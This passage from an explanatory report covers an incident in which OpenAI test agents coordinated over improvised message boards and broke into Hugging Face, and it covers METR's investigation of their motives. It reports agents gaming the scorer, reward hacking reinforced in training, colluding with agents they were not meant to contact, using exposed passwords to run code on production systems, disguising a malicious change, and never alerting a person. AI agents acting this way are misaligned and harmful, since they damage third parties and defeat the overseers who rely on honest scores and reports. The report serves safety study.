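3. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the store. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.
4. On 8 July, agents in the new tests started another message board. More than 50 were using it within a few hours.
5. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used exposed passwords and security flaws to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the production systems that process its datasets and downloaded four private collections of code.
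6. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved.

About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

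### Why the agents joined

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they believed a grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about how the scoring worked.

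METR had AI agents analyse the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure for the group | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
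| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, understanding or reaching the scorer seemed to be the main motive. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another concluded that the activity was malicious and decided not to take part. A third had itself found the Hugging Face passwords, but vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

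None of the agents is known to have alerted a person. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered it. If each of 1,300 agents had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the probability that none would do so is about two in a million. Yet the large number of agents gave OpenAI almost no protection. Some agents didn't see any way to report a problem, which an owner could fix by giving every agent a way to contact a human.

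### How one owner supplied the conditions

Each agent had its own task and score, so they were not a team with a common payoff. But no agent lost anything when another passed, and a general method of deceiving the scorer would have helped them all.

OpenAI traces part of the agents' objective to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it, which made such behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's analysis, this kind of cheating increased during the training that led to the research model.

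Training also encouraged the agents to cooperate. OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and the research model's training particularly emphasised persistence and collaboration. In rare cases, agents learned to use improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and training reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. Erasing the old messages in July couldn't remove what the model had learned.

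The package store was the channel, and it could also connect agents that never ran at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left there, and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

OpenAI's agents shared information freely with agents they weren't supposed to contact, whereas the o3 agents in Yadav and colleagues' simulated company withheld information that their prompts told them to share. In both cases, the owner's instructions poorly predicted whether the agents would cooperate.

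### Limits of the investigation

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The investigators were not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They were also not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's account of the training has no outside check.

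The investigators couldn't run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using about $400,000 worth of free access. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they described. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had deliberately disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR noticed no outright lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

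OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions disclosed in the report. Critics replied that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company under investigation sets its scope, edits the result and decides whether to invite the investigators back. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from allowing such investigations.

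These limits matter more for the findings about the agents' motives, which rest on written reasoning that another AI model selected and summarised. The findings about the message board and the attack are more certain, because both left extensive records and Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself.

OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But METR says the instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw, so they were not simply following a badly worded prompt.

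### Missed warnings and a state investigation

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the June alert, after which staff let the test continue. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the agents' messages and shut down the operation in early July, but that the agents then built a new board. In its later report, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

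California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Bonta was among the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, when he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

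### Many copies or one group

The agents in the incident may have been copies of a model each pursuing its own score, or a group acting as a unit. If each agent pursues only its own score, the owner should be able to remove the reason to collude by changing the tasks and rewards. If the agents aim to benefit the group, they may keep helping one another even after those changes.

Suppose an agent values each other agent's success at *λ* times its own. It has a probability *p* of passing its task, and could give up that chance in an experiment that would add *B* expected passes among the others. It should volunteer if

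*λB* > *p*.

At *λ* = 0 an agent cares only about itself, and at *λ* = 1 it cares about every agent equally. If the experiment would raise 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, *B* is 3. An agent with a 2% chance of passing should then volunteer if *λ* is above about 0.007, while an agent with a 60% chance should volunteer only if *λ* is above 0.2.

Agents on the board volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own runs. This seems to support the group reading only weakly, because agents with little to lose need only a very small *λ* to make such sacrifices. METR found that recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag. One that agreed to end its run early reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that believed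 it had more to lose abandoned a similar experiment minutes before submitting its task, because it thought the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit.

Other evidence is harder to explain by self-interest. Agents often shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of free-riding. Explicit trades were rare. A coordinator that called itself PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents often followed them.

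However, the group was not very unified. Agents duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and sometimes had to pressure reluctant volunteers. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The evidence seems to best fit agents that mostly pursued their own scores but had also learned to help others. A trained habit of collaboration could produce much of the sharing without any common plan or loyalty to the group.

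Experiments could separate these explanations:

- Tell some agents that they have already passed, and see whether they keep helping. Agents that want only their own score should stop.
- Hold the benefit to others fixed and vary what a volunteer stands to lose. The point at which agents stop volunteering gives an estimate of *λ*.
- Give full credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If the collusion disappears, the agents were probably pursuing the score.
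- Replace some of the other agents with a different developer's model. If cooperation falls, it depends partly on recognising similar agents.

OpenAI has reported that, in preliminary tests, its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the prompt and software of its commercial products. This suggests that configuration can greatly reduce such attacks, though the tests didn't measure whether agents would still cooperate in other ways. As long as outsiders have no access to the research model, they will have to run the experiments above on other models, which may behave differently.
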